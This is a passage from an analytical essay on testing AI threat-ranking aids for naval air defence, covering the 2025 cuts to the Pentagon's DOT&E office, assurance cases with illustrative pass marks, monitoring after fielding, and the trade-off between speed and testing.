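DOT&E, the office that wrote the American manual, lost most of its civilian posts less than six months later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited it to 30 civilian posts in a memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that affected the Department of Defense's ability to field the best systems quickly. He also estimated savings of more than $300 million a year.

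Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff before the memo, 82 of them civilians. Congressional auditors later counted 126 authorised civilian posts, some presumably vacant. The cut was therefore 63% of the civilians in post, or 76% of the authorised civilian posts.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove independent oversight. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, raised the more practical objection that the memo also ended the use of contractors, who had filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

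A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) supported much of this criticism. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but had left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a faster purchasing route. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

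In an August 2026 letter, members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts (U.S. Senate, 2026). They complained that the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts, and noted that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Congress had already passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

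The armed services still test through their own agencies, but an air defence aid is now less likely to be challenged by anyone outside the service buying it. Outsiders also lose an important source, because much of the public evidence on the US Navy's ship self-defence tests comes from DOT&E's reports. Without the department's analysis, they cannot judge how much time the cuts have saved.

### An assurance case for a threat-ranking aid

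The rules don't set pass marks, so each programme has to argue that its evidence is sufficient. An assurance case sets out that argument. It starts with a claim about a particular use and breaks it into sub-claims that evidence can support or refute.

Consider an aid that ranks air threats for the frigate in the earlier examples. The claim might be that crews with the aid engage more attackers in time than crews without it, and that any increase in mistaken engagements stays below an agreed limit. It would apply only to one version of the software, within these limits:

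- **Radar:** one model, turning every four seconds, with its antenna 16 m above the water and at least 85% detection on each scan.
- **Threats:** up to eight attackers at once, limited to listed types of missile, aircraft and drone.
- **Airspace:** open sea and coastal waters, with up to 200 tracks and no more than moderate rain.
- **Crews:** complete teams that have trained with the aid and recently passed a test without it.
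- **Use:** the crew must approve every shot, and the aid has no connection to the launchers.

The numbers are illustrative, but a real case needs limits this specific. The claim "effective against air threats" would cover a new drone that nobody had tested the aid against.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Each track stays on the same aircraft until the crew decides | Recordings and live flights with known positions, scored separately for crossings, turns and radar gaps | A friendly and a hostile aircraft swap tracks, and nobody notices in time |
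| Friendly and civilian aircraft rarely rank as serious threats | Logs from beside a working radar, plus friendly jets flown with IFF off | One group, such as jets returning with dead transponders, often ranks near the top |
| The most urgent attackers rank near the top | Attacks written by an independent team and scored by simulated damage | A "closest first" rule limits damage just as well |
| Crews do better with the aid | Trials with complete crews, hard cases and planted errors | Crews engage more attackers but also fire on clearly more friendly aircraft |
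| The crew can work safely when an input fails | Exercises in which testers cut IFF, the data link or part of the radar without warning | Crews keep following the ranking after the failure |

Testers should agree on the pass marks before they see any results. For the identity sub-claim, one mark could be that the aid ranks no more than one civilian track in 10,000 as a serious threat. About 30,000 logged flights without an error would support that, but most of those flights would be airliners, so friendly jets with failed transponders need a separate test. If 60 such flights produce no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, the aid on a ship that encounters one such jet a day could rank one as a serious threat about every three weeks.

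The pass mark for the ranking sub-claim might be that the attacker due to strike first is among the top three tracks in at least 95% of attacks. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need 59 attacks without a failure, or 93 with one failure. The attacks would have to differ in more than small details, because near-copies of one attack would not count as separate tests.

The crew sub-claim is the hardest to prove, because a trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose crews fire on 10% of hard-to-recognise friendly aircraft both with and without the aid, in 200 cases each. Even if the cases are independent, the result rules out only an increase of more than about 5 percentage points. Whoever approves the aid has to decide whether an increase of that size would be acceptable. Good results on recorded tracks cannot supply the missing evidence. CNAS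 (2025), a Washington research group, notes that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations.

All five sub-claims also have to be true at once. If reviewers give each a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. The ranking and crew tests may depend on the same simulation, in which case a mistake in it would undermine both.

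A programme can sometimes keep an aid after a sub-claim is defeated. If the aid fails only in heavy rain, the programme can exclude heavy rain from the claim. But if the aid ranks returning friendly jets as threats, excluding those jets would make it useless to a carrier's escort, so the developers would have to fix the fault and test the aid again.

The main objection to assurance cases is that people write them to win approval, so they collect supporting evidence and overlook evidence against. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Stating in advance which findings would defeat the case reduces this risk, especially if the programme pays a separate team to look for them.

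### After approval

An approval covers the version that the testers examined. Suppose the old version is wrong on 200 of 10,000 recorded tracks, and an update corrects 150 of those errors but makes 100 new ones. Accuracy rises from 98% to 98.5%, but the update could make the aid more dangerous if most of the new errors involve friendly jets. Testers should therefore compare the versions track by track as well as on average.

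The directive requires new tests after software changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded. This is difficult if updates arrive constantly, as they do in the US Army's new command platform. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that the platform combines more than 40 applications, and that security teams scan new software continuously. These scans can find malicious code, but they do not measure whether a threat ranking has become less accurate.

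A practical compromise is to replay a withheld set of recordings through every update, and to repeat crew trials only when the display, the type of model or a substantial share of the rankings changes. Testers need to keep adding recordings, because developers who repeatedly see their scores on the same set can end up tuning the aid to it.

Logs let analysts check the aid while it is in service. The system should record the software version, inputs and screen output, which accident investigators would need, as well as whether and when the crew followed each recommendation. Analysts can easily establish an airliner's true identity the next day, so they can calculate how often crews accepted wrong advice about civilian traffic and how often they overrode correct advice.

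Logs can also reveal distribution shift. If the aid flagged 2% of tracks in testing, it should flag 100 of the next 5,000, give or take 20. A count of 150 is a reason to investigate. The cause could be a worn radar or a new air route, but it could also be a real attack, so an automatic shutdown would be a mistake.

This method is much worse at revealing a shift in the attackers, because there are so few of them. If the aid's recognition rate falls from 99.9% to 80% against a new drone, there is still an 11% chance that it will recognise all of the next ten. Militaries can find out sooner by flying captured or copied drones past their radars.

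A failed input needs a much quicker response. Suppose a working IFF system misses 5% of replies, and three aircraft already known to be friendly all fail to reply at the same check. If misses are independent, this would happen by chance about once in 8,000 checks, so the ship's own IFF has probably failed. At one check a minute, an alert based on this pattern would give a false alarm about once every five or six days. However, the aid needs a source other than IFF to identify the three aircraft as friendly. On *Gettysburg*, the data link that reported friendly positions had also failed, so a ship should have a further reference, such as its own helicopter.

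After such an alert, the aid should stop counting silence as evidence of hostility and recalculate the ranking. If the old ranking stayed on the screen, the crew would have to correct every score in their heads.

The programme should also agree in advance on when to restrict or withdraw the aid.

| Finding in use | Response |
|---|---|
| The ship meets conditions outside the approved limits | The crew hides the ranking and works from the tracks and identity evidence |
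| An update ranks one group of friendly aircraft higher than before | The ship returns to the previous version |
| Four harmless tracks in 10,000 rank as serious threats, against an approved rate of one | All ships with that version suspend the ranking until testers find the cause |
| A crew fails its regular test without the aid | The crew retrains before using the aid on watch |

If the true rate were still one in 10,000, four or more errors would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A stricter trigger of two errors would suspend a sound aid about a quarter of the time.

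The manual supports this approach, since it requires testers to help monitor fielded systems and mentions returning to earlier versions or safer modes. But withdrawing an aid is safe only if the crew can still do the job without it. In the Army exercise that Axios describes, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. An air defence crew would need a similar backup and regular practice.

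### Speed against testing

The Pentagon argues that it must move quickly because its forces are already under attack, above all from drones. Hegseth issued a directive in October 2026 to accelerate counter-drone work. A spokesperson said the counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Vincent describes a corrected memo issued in November as an attempt to reform lengthy approval processes (2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

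A CSIS paper argues that Russia improves its autonomous systems with every engagement, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Crews without an aid also make mistakes, and testers who compare an aid with perfection will overlook the people who die while it waits for approval. But CSIS wants experiments to be done in training and exercises and evaluated systematically, so its argument gives little support to cutting the number of testers.

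Critics argue that a bad system can do damage that more speed will not repair. Gallego warned that American forces could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after incidents involving hastily fielded systems, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents deliberately. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth stressed the danger of undetected faults to the troops themselves. At the September hearing that Oliverio covered, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, much as Bode and Watts do, that a person who supervises several AI systems may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong recommendation.

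Whether to test an aid for longer before using it depends partly on how many attacks there are. Suppose a base faces 100 attackers a month, and an aid would reduce the share that the crew misses from 10% to 7%. If the base spent three more weeks on testing, the crew would miss about two extra attackers in that time. Suppose also a 20% chance that the aid has a hidden fault, which the tests would find and which would otherwise cause one mistaken engagement a month for six months. The expected harm from skipping the tests is then 1.2 mistaken engagements. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the base should use the aid immediately.

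With one attacker a month, the same delay would let through only 0.02 extra attackers on average, so the base should finish the tests. It should probably finish them during the heavy attack too if the likely victim of a mistake is an airliner with hundreds of people on board. The 20% is a guess in either case, and someone who wants to field the aid can easily choose a lower figure.

The base can often avoid the choice by using the aid in stages. It could start with fast, low tracks far from any air route, where the aid saves the most time and is least likely to endanger civilians. Meanwhile, the aid could rank all other tracks without showing the results to the crew. Testers could use this time to disable IFF in a simulator and plant wrong advice, even if only a few crews were available.

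A staged start would not reveal every problem. An attacker might choose an air route because the defenders were not using the aid there, and data from a few crews would be too limited to show a modest rise in mistaken engagements. An emergency approval should therefore expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the programme produces the missing evidence. Otherwise the military has little reason to finish the tests once the aid is in service, and crews may depend on software whose error rates nobody has measured.
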